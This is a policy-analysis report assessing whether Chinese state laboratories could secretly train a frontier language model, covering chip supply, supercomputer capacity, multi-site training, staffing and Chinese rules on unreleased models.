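Organisations on the list have obtained small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Harbin Institute of Technology had bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model, and that the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China had bought one in December 2022. Both universities were on the list at the time. The PLA's known purchases were also small and scattered.

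A more recent case may involve far more chips. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the cloud provider Megaspeed on 24 November. Officials suspected Megaspeed of routing restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Alibaba denies that its subsidiary diverted any chips, and Singapore is still investigating.

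That account does not connect Megaspeed's chips to any of the four hosts. The 4,704 A100s at Shanghai AI Laboratory are not evidence of smuggling either, since Nvidia could sell that chip to civilian buyers in China until the second half of 2022. A secret host could have collected several thousand restricted cards through dealers, but no public record shows a purchase of that size.

### How much Chinese output a cluster would take

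There is no reliable public count of the AI chips China makes. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Kessler's figure comes from the US government, which was defending its export controls, and Huawei's is a plan, so actual production in 2026 could be well below 600,000.

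Huawei's deliveries provide a rough check on estimates of Chinese chip production. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a September 2025 speech, stated that the company had deployed more than 300 Atlas 900 supernodes since launching them in March. Each holds up to 384 Ascend 910Cs, so 300 full ones would contain about 115,000 chips, or about 19,000 for each month since the launch. Some of those chips probably contained parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made before the United States cut off that supply, so deliveries may overstate what Chinese factories could produce.

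The table shows the share of Huawei's total output that each cluster would take, assuming 0.8 PFLOPS per card. The first two cluster sizes are the ends of the lower bar, and the third is the size needed for a 90-day training run as large as Grok 4's at 25% utilisation.

| Assumed output | 5 EFLOPS (6,250 cards) | 20 EFLOPS (25,000 cards) | 260 EFLOPS (325,000 cards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 a year | 11 days | 1.5 months | 20 months |
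| 19,000 a month | 10 days | 1.3 months | 17 months |
| 600,000 a year | 4 days | 15 days | 6.5 months |

No host would get all of Huawei's output. Huawei had already sold its supernodes to more than 20 customers by September 2025, and China's AI companies want the same chips. A laboratory that received a tenth of the output would need between five weeks and 15 months to collect enough cards for a run at the lower bar, which is feasible for a patient buyer with government support. A run at the upper bar would require the state to divert more than half a year of Huawei's entire production from other customers, even in the table's most optimistic row.

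Huawei's next products could make the lower bar easier to reach. Xu announced the Atlas 950, a supernode of 8,192 chips, for the last quarter of 2026. Huawei rates it at 8 EFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, which suggests about 4 EFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, so two supernodes would be enough for a run at the low end. Huawei expects one supernode to process 4.91 million tokens per second in training. At that rate, it would process 38 trillion tokens in 90 days, more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, although the speed depends heavily on model size.

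In the same roadmap, Huawei split the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR, mainly for running finished models, was due in early 2026, and the 950DT, for training, in the fourth quarter. Cloud Brain III's first 10 EFLOPS entered trial operation in mid-October, so the laboratory probably installed most of the cards before the 950DT was widely available. The cards are therefore more likely to be the older 910C, unless Huawei gave the laboratory early 950DTs.

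### Sugon 8000

China also has chip suppliers other than Huawei. Sugon's cluster in Zhengzhou had 60,000 accelerator cards in April 2026, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). By July it had 100,000, and the roughly 40,000 added cards probably used none of Huawei's output.

The cluster is the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet, a platform that gives researchers and companies access to computers in different cities. Sugon built the network under the guidance of the Ministry of Science and Technology, and people from Sugon's computing-services company speak for the platform. The core node may be separate from the older supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou, but this makes little difference to US export controls because both Sugon and that centre are on the Entity List.

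Demand for the machine is high. The journalist 赵 (2026) reports in *“需求爆炸”！2026世界人工智能大会传出重要信号* that the 100,000-card pool opened on 9 July and was full within a week. It was handling more than 150,000 jobs a day, with a peak of over 500,000. The platform as a whole had more than 1.4 million registered users.

These users include universities, research institutes, companies and individuals. They simulate turbulence and protein folding, design antibodies and train language models. A research institute in Henan used the platform to build Dr.Hyper, a system that questions patients about high blood pressure and draws on 170,000 patient records.

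Very large jobs also run there. 赵 mentions several uses at the scale of 10,000 cards, including training large models. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that more than 20 applications had run on the full system by October. The operators can therefore clear the whole machine for one user, though probably for hours or days, not months.

Sugon does not seem to have published a peak speed for the completed machine, but an earlier product allows an estimate. In December 2025 Sugon presented a cluster of 10,240 cards with a stated speed of more than 5 EFLOPS, or about 0.5 PFLOPS per card. If the cards in Sugon 8000 are similar and the stated speed is for 16-bit numbers, the machine's 16-bit peak is about 50 EFLOPS. If the stated speed is for 8-bit numbers, the 16-bit peak is about 25 EFLOPS.

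### What it would take to match Cloud Brain III

At 30% utilisation, the first 10 EFLOPS of Cloud Brain III would perform about 2.3×10^25 operations in 90 days. At the same utilisation, Sugon 8000 would need

10 EFLOPS ÷ 50 EFLOPS = 20% of its cards

for the same 90 days. That is 20,000 cards. Alternatively, the operators could give the run the entire machine for 18 days.

Sugon's cards may also be less efficient than Huawei's. No one has published a utilisation figure for a long language-model run on them. The next table shows the effect of lower utilisation.

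| 16-bit peak of Sugon 8000 | Utilisation | Share needed for 90 days | Time needed on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 EFLOPS | 30% | 20% | 18 days |
| 50 EFLOPS | 20% | 30% | 27 days |
| 25 EFLOPS | 30% | 40% | 36 days |
| 25 EFLOPS | 20% | 60% | 54 days |

Even in the worst case, the machine is big enough for the run. But matching Grok 4, the upper bar, would take the whole machine about 13 months even on the favourable assumptions, which is too long to be worthwhile.

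A secret run would have to displace other users because the machine is full. With 100,000 cards busy all day and 150,000 jobs a day, an average job uses about 16 card-hours. Taking 20,000 cards for 90 days would use 43 million card-hours, enough for about 2.7 million average jobs. If the operators spread the cuts evenly, every group, from protein researchers to small companies, would lose a fifth of its computing time.

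The operators would probably free the cards another way. Stopping two jobs of 10,000 cards each would free the same capacity and affect only two customers, most likely companies or institutes training large models. The operators could also move small jobs to other computing centres on the platform. The easiest time to reserve cards is before users have access to them. If Sugon had held back half of the 40,000 cards it added between April and July, no users would have lost computing time, and outsiders would have had fewer displaced users to hear from.

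A host would still need someone with authority over the platform to approve the reservation. Any of the four could apply for ordinary computing time, but a request for 20,000 cards for three months would probably have to come from a ministry or the central leadership. A laboratory that answers mainly to a city or province, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory or Zhejiang Lab, would find that harder to arrange than a military institution with an order from the Central Military Commission.

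### LineShine

LineShine would be a more unusual place to train a language model because it has no separate accelerators. Each of its 22,680 nodes has two processors with built-in matrix units. Dongarra puts LineShine's peak speed at 2.7 EFLOPS in 64-bit, 5.4 in 32-bit and 11 in 16-bit, which is slightly more than the headline speed of Cloud Brain III's first phase.

The processors have enough memory bandwidth to avoid the problem that makes NUDT's MT-3000 so slow. Each reads about 4 terabytes per second from its fast memory and performs up to 241 TFLOPS in 16-bit, so it needs about 60 operations per byte read to stay busy, while an H800 needs almost 300. The nodes are also well connected. Each can exchange 1.6 terabits per second with the rest of the machine, which relative to its arithmetic speed is about what an H800 gets inside a single server.

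Software is the more likely obstacle. Dongarra reports that well-tuned calculations reach more than 40% of the matrix units' speed, but a whole training run also includes communication and other work. LineShine reached 1.54 EFLOPS on the satellite-data model, which is 14% of its 16-bit peak. The share would be higher if that job used only some of the nodes. At 30% utilisation, the machine would perform about 2.6×10^25 operations in 90 days, roughly twice as many as at 14%.

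The national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen runs LineShine. Most of the machine's known users are scientists who model the climate, materials, earthquakes, aircraft or the brain, and several have had almost all of it to themselves. One group searched 10 trillion possible drug compounds on 20,480 nodes in 22.6 hours. A 90-day training run would occupy the machine for nearly 100 times as long as that search and displace the research LineShine is known for.

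NUDT has a personal link to the project through LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, who worked on Tianhe-2 at NUDT before moving to Sun Yat-sen University. This does not give NUDT any right to use the machine, but people there would know whom to ask for access.

### The national computing network

China's government wants to connect machines like these so that people can use computing power as a public utility. The National Supercomputing Internet is the most developed part of this plan. In April 2026 it offered more than 200,000 accelerator cards, and by July it had more than 250,000 in over 30 centres. Peng Cheng's China Computing Network has a similar purpose. The government's broader project, the national integrated computing network, is supposed to link such systems.

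| System | Run by | Peak speed in 16-bit | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugon 8000 | Sugon, for the National Supercomputing Internet | about 25 to 50 EFLOPS, estimated | universities, institutes, companies, individuals |
| LineShine | national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen | 11 EFLOPS | mostly scientific research groups |
| National Supercomputing Internet, all sites | more than 30 centres | up to about 125 EFLOPS if all cards match Sugon's | 1.4 million registered users |

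The last row adds up cards that are in different places and probably of very different ages, so most of that capacity is unusable for a single training run. The total is nominally half of what a Grok 4-sized run needs.

### Why distant clusters do not simply add up

The simplest way to train one model at two sites is to keep a full copy at each. The copies start identical but process different text. After every step, the sites exchange their proposed corrections, average them and update both copies in the same way.

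Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE shows how much data this involves. It has 718 billion parameters, and a correction for each one takes 2 bytes in 16-bit. Each site therefore has to send about 1.4 terabytes after every step. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, that takes

1.44×10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^11 bits per second ≈ 115 seconds.

The step itself took Huawei's cluster 17.2 seconds. If both sites wait for the exchange, they sit idle 87% of the time and together do about a quarter of the work one could do alone. The link would have to carry about 670 gigabits per second for the pair to match a single cluster, and about ten times that to keep idle time near 10%.

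Splitting one copy of the model between two cities would be even worse. The chips would have to exchange tokens between the cities in every layer, and each exchange would have to finish before the next calculation could start. Xu gives a delay of 2.1 microseconds for Huawei's newest connections, which have a range of a little over 200 metres. A signal in optical fibre takes about 7 milliseconds to travel from Shenzhen to Zhengzhou, more than 3,000 times as long. The government's 2023 plan for the national network aimed to keep delays between its main hubs to 20 milliseconds or less, which is fast enough for sending a job to a distant computer but far too slow for exchanging tokens in every layer.

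Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone between exchanges. If the two sites in the example exchanged corrections every 100 steps instead of every step, they would lose only about 6% of their time. Google DeepMind described one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023 and tested it on models with up to 400 million parameters. The American company Prime Intellect later used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across several continents. That run took about 6×10^22 operations, less than 1% of the lower bar. The longer the copies train apart, the more they diverge, and a host would take a risk by relying on the method for a much larger model.

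Google and OpenAI have both trained leading models across several data centres. They control those data centres and can use the same chips and software in each, linked by fast private connections. The Chinese state machines are far less alike. Cloud Brain III uses Ascends, Sugon 8000 uses other accelerators and LineShine uses CPUs, so engineers would have to write and debug a separate version of the training software for each. Small differences in rounding between the chips would also make errors harder to trace.

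Cloud Brain III and LineShine are the most plausible pair to combine, since both are in Shenzhen and the state could lay fast cables between them. Together they would perform at most 3.5×10^25 operations in 90 days, at 30% utilisation on Cloud Brain III and 14% on LineShine. That is only 50% more than Cloud Brain III would perform alone, and a larger share of Sugon 8000 would provide the same amount more easily.

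A second site is much more useful for reinforcement learning. Other clusters can generate the practice answers while the main one updates the model. The answers are just text, so the only large transfer is the updated model. Sending Pangu Ultra MoE at 8 bits per parameter over the same 100-gigabit link would take about a minute, and the main cluster could keep running during the transfer.

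## Whether the laboratories have the people

Of the four hosts, only Shanghai AI Laboratory has a publicly documented team that still trains very large models. Peng Cheng Laboratory trained one in 2021 with a lot of help from Huawei, and there is no comparable evidence for Zhejiang Lab or NUDT. The state could fill the gaps with engineers from companies, some of whom already need its permission to travel abroad, but an order alone would not be enough to move a working team.

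### The skills a run needs

A pretraining team first has to clean its raw text, which is a large engineering job. For PanGu-α, Zeng and colleagues trained a spam filter on 10,000 junk documents and picked 724 sensitive words by hand, dropping any web page that contained more than three of them. Removing duplicates was harder. The standard method took more than eight hours to process less than 200 megabytes, so 500 gigabytes would have taken over two years. The team wrote its own method, which took three and a half hours.

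Newer models also need other kinds of data. The *Intern-S1-Pro* team cut figures out of scientific PDFs and had other models describe them, which produced about 270 billion tokens of captions. It then used a small model to remove garbled or repetitive captions.

The second skill is distributed, or parallel, training. The PanGu-α team combined five techniques, including giving groups of chips different text, different layers or different pieces of the same layer. A poor combination leaves chips idle or makes them run out of memory.

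Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because it usually uses one software system to generate answers and another to update the model. Small rounding differences can make the two systems assign different probabilities to the same answer, or even send the same token to different experts. The Intern-S1-Pro team designed its two systems together to prevent these mismatches. For the earlier *Intern-S1*, the laboratory reported a tenfold cut in reinforcement-learning costs compared with public baselines.

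Someone also has to test the model well enough to notice what has gone wrong. Intern-S1-Pro beat a specialised biology model by 52.5 to 39.2 on average across 21 tasks, although both had trained on the same underlying data. A team that looked only at the average would miss the four tasks on which Intern-S1-Pro did worse, including an RNA task where it scored 34.5 against the specialist's 63.1.

The hardest skill to acquire from outside is practical judgement, such as knowing which warning signs to ignore and when to stop a training run. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), by a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls this "the tacit layer" and argues that it stops spreading when people can't travel. It can still spread within China, because engineers change jobs and companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei publish unusually detailed technical reports.

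### How large a team has to be

DeepSeek credited about 150 researchers and engineers in its December 2024 report on V3, but listed only 18 people as core contributors to R1.

In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, studied the 223 people who wrote five DeepSeek papers. Only 31 had worked on all five. Zegart and Johnston could trace the careers of 201, and more than half of these had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

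So a reasonable yardstick is 150 people, with a few dozen who stay from one model to the next. China has many more researchers than that. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference, and found that 47% of those it ranked in the top fifth of the field took their first degree in China and about 28% worked there. The Berlin-based China institute MERICS (2025) lists a large talent pool among the country's strengths and limited access to advanced chips among its weaknesses.

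These figures only loosely indicate who could run a secret training project. A good conference paper may need only eight GPUs, and its author may never have dealt with a failed one in a cluster of 10,000.

### Staff and leaders at the four hosts

Peng Cheng's total staff is much larger than its language-model team. MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* reports around 410 scientists in fields designated as frontier and strategic. These fields include interactive media and networks for aerospace, so most of the 410 have probably never trained a large model. A 2022 notice for the laboratory's joint doctoral programme mentions 31 academicians, members of China's top scientific academies. Many academicians hold posts elsewhere, and they are not the staff who operate a cluster day to day.

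The laboratory depends heavily on universities. Its director, Gao Wen, was also a dean at Peking University in 2023, according to China Daily's *Gao Wen* (2023). TalentAI's *鹏城实验室&北京大学深圳研究生院「AI for Science」学者招聘* is a joint advertisement by the two institutions for professors in AI for science. One of the laboratory's research offices, which works on 6G networks, says its team comes from four universities in Shanghai, Chengdu, Xi'an and Changsha.

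The doctoral programme had seven partner universities in 2022 and planned to add five more, including Beihang, one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence". Students take courses at their university and do research at the laboratory on topics from national projects. Each student has a supervisor from the university, one from the laboratory and one from a company. The programme is a good way to find young engineers but a poor source of staff for a secret run, because doctoral students need to publish and usually leave after four years.

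Shanghai AI Laboratory recruits for the skills a frontier training run needs. Its campus notice for 2026 graduates advertised more than 100 posts in six categories, from research to support. The research topics included large models and reinforcement learning, and the engineering topics included distributed training, compilers and adapting software to AI chips. The laboratory also promised work on major national projects. The number of people it hired is not public.

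Zhejiang Lab's director, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba's cloud business, so he knows large computer systems and many of the people who build them. Senior PLA officers lead NUDT. It has good systems engineers, including the Merak group and the Tianhe designers, but there is no public count of its language-model staff.

| Host | Leader | Public evidence on staff | Largest language model its staff are known to have trained |
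|---|---|---|---|
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Gao Wen, also of Peking University | about 410 scientists in strategic fields | about 200 billion parameters |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen, also of Tsinghua University | 177 authors on one model report | 1 trillion parameters, from an existing model |
| Zhejiang Lab | Wang Jian, founder of Alibaba Cloud | no reliable current total | 72 billion parameters, from an existing model |
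| NUDT | PLA officers | no count of AI staff | 20 billion parameters, in a software test |

### Author lists as evidence

The PanGu-α paper lists 38 authors but not their employers, so readers cannot tell from it how many came from Peng Cheng, Huawei or Peking University. The acknowledgements list all three, including two Huawei units, the Central Software Institute and the company's AI research arm, Noah's Ark Lab. Among the senior authors, Liu Qun and Jiang Xin worked at Noah's Ark, and Tian Yonghong was a Peking University professor with a post at Peng Cheng.

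Huawei's role was probably larger than its share of the names on the paper. The chips, the training framework and the cloud platform were all Huawei products, and few people outside the company could have fixed them in 2021. Peng Cheng's staff gained experience from the project, but the paper is poor evidence that they could repeat it without Huawei.

The Intern reports also don't show each institution's share of the authors. Intern-S1-Pro lists all 177 of its authors under Shanghai AI Laboratory, but some have other affiliations. Lin Dahua, for example, is a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and a co-founder of SenseTime.

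The lists are more useful for checking whether a team stays together. *Intern-S2-Preview*, published about five months after Intern-S1-Pro, has at least 118 authors. Of those names, 72 also appear on the earlier report, so roughly 60% of the later group had probably worked on the earlier model. This is a sizeable stable core, more than twice the size of the group of 31 who worked on all five DeepSeek papers, although staying for two papers is easier than staying for five.

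A smaller group can handle a more limited project. *Intern-S2-Mobius* has only 47 authors, about 25 of them core contributors.

All these counts have the same weaknesses. The Intern-S1-Pro and Intern-S2-Preview lists are alphabetical, so a student who ran a few tests looks the same as the engineer who designed the training system. Two people can share a name, and one person can have two employers. People who did essential work may also be missing. Zeng and colleagues, for example, thank 12 non-authors for their support. A laboratory could also leave its most sensitive staff off a public paper.

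With those limits, Shanghai's team is about the size of DeepSeek's. It has less experience pretraining a very large model from random weights, which it has not publicly done since InternLM in 2023.

### Pay and movement

There seems to be no reliable comparison of pay at state laboratories and AI companies. Top pay at the companies is very high. Chinese media reported in late 2024 that Xiaomi had offered Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek-V2, about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year. Luo joined Xiaomi in 2025.

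Companies also attract the people with the most relevant foreign experience. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI in 2025 to lead its language-model and AI-infrastructure departments. It has since hired a second OpenAI researcher, according to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team*. Both graduated from Tsinghua, and a state laboratory might also have wanted them.

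Some people move from companies to state-backed institutes. He Conghui, who leads work on training data at the Shanghai laboratory, previously worked at Tencent's WeChat, according to OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers*. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, came from the online retailer JD.com. Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026) reports that 40% of the team at the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, a separate institute in the city, have substantial engineering experience at leading technology companies, and that the average age is 33. It also lists good computing resources and flexibility as attractions. The city government has an interest in describing its institute this way, but the figures are some evidence that company engineers will accept such jobs.

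Movement in the other direction, from state institutions to companies, is harder to measure because no public count covers departures from the four hosts in 2025 or 2026. The best-known case is Yang Zhilin, who worked on the Wu Dao models of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence before he founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

The total cost of salaries would probably not stop a determined host. Paying 150 people an average of 2 million yuan a year would cost 300 million yuan, or about $42 million. That is substantial next to the $75 million to $350 million estimated earlier for a programme at the lower bar, but a central ministry could afford it. Pay scales are a bigger problem, because a laboratory would have trouble keeping its professors happy if it paid a few newcomers ten times as much. It also could not offer shares that might make an engineer rich.

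### What changes under military rules

A civilian laboratory can hire foreigners, give staff university posts and let them publish. NUDT has much less freedom, and even its civilian employees must be Chinese citizens and pass a political review. An engineer who has lived abroad or has a foreign spouse may struggle to pass. If DeepSeek's authors are typical, though, more than half of the people a military host might want have never studied or worked outside China.

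China's state secrets law also requires people who handle secrets to get approval before going abroad. After they leave the post, a cooling-off period limits their travel and choice of job, and for the most sensitive posts it can last several years. These rules depend on the work, so they would also apply at Peng Cheng if the government classified a training run there. The restrictions could matter more than salary to a young engineer who hopes to found a company.

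Publishing matters for careers too. Many NUDT researchers publish openly, but those working on a classified model could not add that work to their public record. The military can compensate with rank, housing, secure employment and internal prizes. It can also assign an officer to a new posting, which no civilian laboratory can do. Lu Yutong's move from NUDT to Sun Yat-sen University shows that senior technical people can leave, at least when they remain in state science.

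The PLA may not need a separate military team. McFaul and colleagues found that it gets much of its AI work from civilian universities and companies. NUDT is also a partner of Peng Cheng, according to CSET's survey of Chinese cyber ranges, which are facilities for practising computer attacks. The partnership concerns cybersecurity, and there is no evidence that it has included training a language model. But cleared NUDT staff could work alongside Peng Cheng's experienced civilian engineers, so NUDT would not have to hire its own.

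### Borrowing engineers from companies

China has assigned scientists to secret projects before. By the official count, 26 ministries and more than 900 factories, institutes and universities helped build the country's first atomic bomb. The physicist Wang Ganchang worked on nuclear weapons under a false name for 17 years. But those scientists already worked for the state, not for private companies with investors and rivals.

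A more recent and closer parallel is a secret government project in Shenzhen to build an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which is used to make the most advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes across the country, and that some Huawei staff slept at work during the week. Recruits included former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines. Some used false names inside the project, and signing bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan. So the state can combine company engineers, high pay and strict secrecy when it cares enough about the result.

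In AI, the state has mostly used open partnerships. MERICS wrote in 2024 that Peng Cheng led an effort to bring laboratories and companies together and pool scarce resources for training foundation models. PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan both came from such partnerships. An unreleased run could use the same arrangement with stricter contracts.

Since the start of 2026, the government has also restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report of 28 September 2026 summarised by the news site InternetUA. Spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies now need permission too, even for short trips. Officials had become more worried after Meta bought the Chinese-founded AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later ordered Meta to undo.

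New exit rules came two weeks before that report. They allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) lists engineers, founders and specialists among those affected. For years, some leading researchers have needed permission to travel, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor.

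These measures keep engineers in China but do not place them in state laboratories, and none of the reports mentions forced secondment. The reports do suggest that officials know who the most important engineers are. A government that can cancel a $2 billion sale could presumably persuade a company to lend 30 people for a year.

Losing thirty people would seriously harm DeepSeek. They would be a fifth of a 150-person team, and a host would want the most experienced ones. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how departures stop projects and unsettle colleagues at American AI companies, where research depends on trust and long-standing teams. Without its core group, DeepSeek might miss a whole generation of models, which would also hurt the PLA because it uses DeepSeek's models.

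Huawei could spare people more easily than DeepSeek because it has far more staff, including the team that builds its Pangu models. A successful run would also help Huawei sell its chips. If Peng Cheng were the host, the simplest arrangement would be for Huawei to second a few dozen engineers who already know the hardware.

### Whether people are the real limit

The argument that talent is the tightest limit depends on where the experienced people work. Bloomberg reported that much of China's elite AI talent developed after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, mostly at technology giants and start-ups. Peng Cheng's best-documented large run predates ChatGPT. A new team given 20,000 cards could easily waste months on faults that an experienced group would fix in days, and a secret team could not ask for help on a public forum.

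State coordination has a mixed record. The 2021 partnerships produced models that were very large for their time, but they did not keep Peng Cheng near the frontier. This was partly because the laboratory lacked computing power, as Cloud Brain II was too small to compete after about 2023. Yet start-ups with a few hundred people overtook the laboratory even though it had early access to chips, money and two of China's largest technology companies.

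The opposing view, that the state can assign people at will, is more convincing for a single run than for a lasting programme. For a single run, a host needs only a few dozen experts for perhaps a year, and Chinese companies employ many times that number. The host can fill the rest of the team with its own staff and graduates. To stay near the frontier for several years, it would have to keep those experts while companies offered them more money, more freedom and newer problems, or keep replacing them with others from the companies.

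Shanghai AI Laboratory could do continued pretraining with its current team. It would probably need some extra pretraining and cluster engineers for a run from scratch at the lower bar, but not a new team. Its researchers cited cost, not a lack of skill, as their reason for building Mobius on Alibaba's model. Peng Cheng would need Huawei's help. Zhejiang Lab and NUDT would have to borrow most of the core group for a run from scratch, although either could probably manage a modest adaptation of an open model on its own.

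## Keeping a trained model unreleased

Chinese law does not require a laboratory to announce a model it trains but does not release. The rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, and China still has no general AI law that might go further. A 90-day run on a machine like Cloud Brain III costs roughly $35 million, which is too little to force a release. By not releasing a model, a laboratory would mainly lose publicity, outside testers and an easy way to justify its next budget.

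### The 2023 measures on generative AI

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. According to *China* (2023), a short Library of Congress legal note, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with six other central regulators, including the education and science ministries.

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers anyone who uses generative AI to produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutions and similar bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public", according to the English translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

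The exemption covers research and development as well as use, so it includes training. It doesn't mention the armed forces, but this makes little difference, because a model that only officers use is not a public service and the PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, not to the ministries that issued the measures.

An earlier draft, from April 2023, was much stricter. According to Singer and Sheehan, it required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Chinese researchers published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied for changes. The law firm Han Kun (2023) lists the exclusion of research and internal applications among the features of the more lenient final version.

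The remaining duties fall on "providers", those who offer a service, including through a programming interface. Providers must use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect copyright and get consent to use personal information. They must explain their training data to inspectors on request. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

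The data rules could still matter later to a laboratory that keeps its model unreleased. AGORA's translation makes clear that a provider's duties extend back to pretraining, so a laboratory that trained on pirated books and then opened the model to the public would become a provider with an unlawful dataset. A host that may later want to release its model therefore has a reason to follow the rules from the start.

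CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* translates a Chinese national standard that also sets safety requirements, in more detail. The standard sets out how developers should keep personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data. It too is written for generative AI services, and CSET doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while competition among Chinese companies is so intense.

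### How the rules work in 2026

The scope clause still determines who has to file. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), an article from the law firm Jincheng Tongda, explains that a company generally need not file a tool that only its staff can use. It normally does have to file if it offers the public a model it trained itself, or an open model that nobody has filed and that it runs on its own servers. This suggests that the duty to file comes from running a service, not from publishing a model's parameters.

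By 30 April 2026, developers had filed 868 generative AI services. Another 530 products had gone through a lighter registration procedure for applications that call a model someone else has filed. That month, regulators began a campaign whose targets included products that had skipped these steps. In its first phase, they took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents for various violations.

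A filed service can't stay secret, because its operator must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Filing reveals little else. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a review by the research company SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The reviewers could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch. Companies may have tested more models privately.

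The exemption is less clear when a laboratory serves other state bodies. The measures don't define "the public", and 朱 and 吕 discuss closed use by a company's own employees. A restricted service for a few ministries would probably be exempt too, since ordinary people could not use it.

Other laws do apply to training. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article in the prosecutors' newspaper 检察日报, reports that in September 2025 police found that a supplier of AI training data had processed facial data without the required privacy assessment. They penalised the company and ordered it to correct the problem. The same privacy law would apply to a secret laboratory, at least on paper, but it does not require anyone to announce a model.

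China's trial rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, come closest to imposing a duty on development itself. They require an extra expert review of projects to develop models that could mobilise the public or steer opinion, and the institution must register these projects on a government platform. It is debatable whether a model with no public users falls under this heading. Even if it does, officials would learn of the project through registration, but the public would not.

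### Laws under preparation

Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) reports that the State Council and the national legislature both included a broader AI law in their plans for 2026. The legislature's plan calls only for research and drafting, with a review "as circumstances allow" (视情). In early November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed that China still had no unified national AI law.

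The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, made the most relevant recent statement on 3 November. According to 每经网's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026), a business news report, the agency wants safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle. It also wants companies that develop or operate AI to disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities.

The phrase "whole life cycle" could include training, but the agency described the reporting duties under the heading of companies and announced no requirement to register a training run. It also promised to reduce the cost of compliance. Legal scholars face similar pressure from business. 财新网's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) describes a draft law from Zhejiang University that responds to complaints about too many procedures before launch.

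Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong, so a future law could be stricter than these signals suggest. Even a law requiring developers to report large training runs to the government would not make those runs public, and the government could exempt its own secret projects.

Export rules now treat releasing a model differently from keeping it unreleased. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The 商务部 (2026) announcement already requires developers to register before they transfer ownership of these technologies abroad, license them for use abroad or come under foreign control. Training a model in China and keeping it there is not among the listed triggers for registration.

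财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Publishing such a model openly would qualify for an automatic licence. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) adds that letting foreign customers use a restricted model through an app or programming interface would not count as exporting it. The draft therefore adds only a little paperwork to releasing a model and does not affect a laboratory that keeps its model to itself.

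### Why civilian laboratories publish

Laboratories face pressure to publish from funders, recruits and policy. A city government that has paid for a laboratory can point to downloads, papers and prizes, but it can't show a secret model to voters in the national scientific competition. Young researchers need publications for their next job. Peng Cheng Laboratory runs an open-source community, so openness is part of its public mission.

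Openness is also national policy, and China's planning agency said it would keep encouraging open development. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads in the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones.

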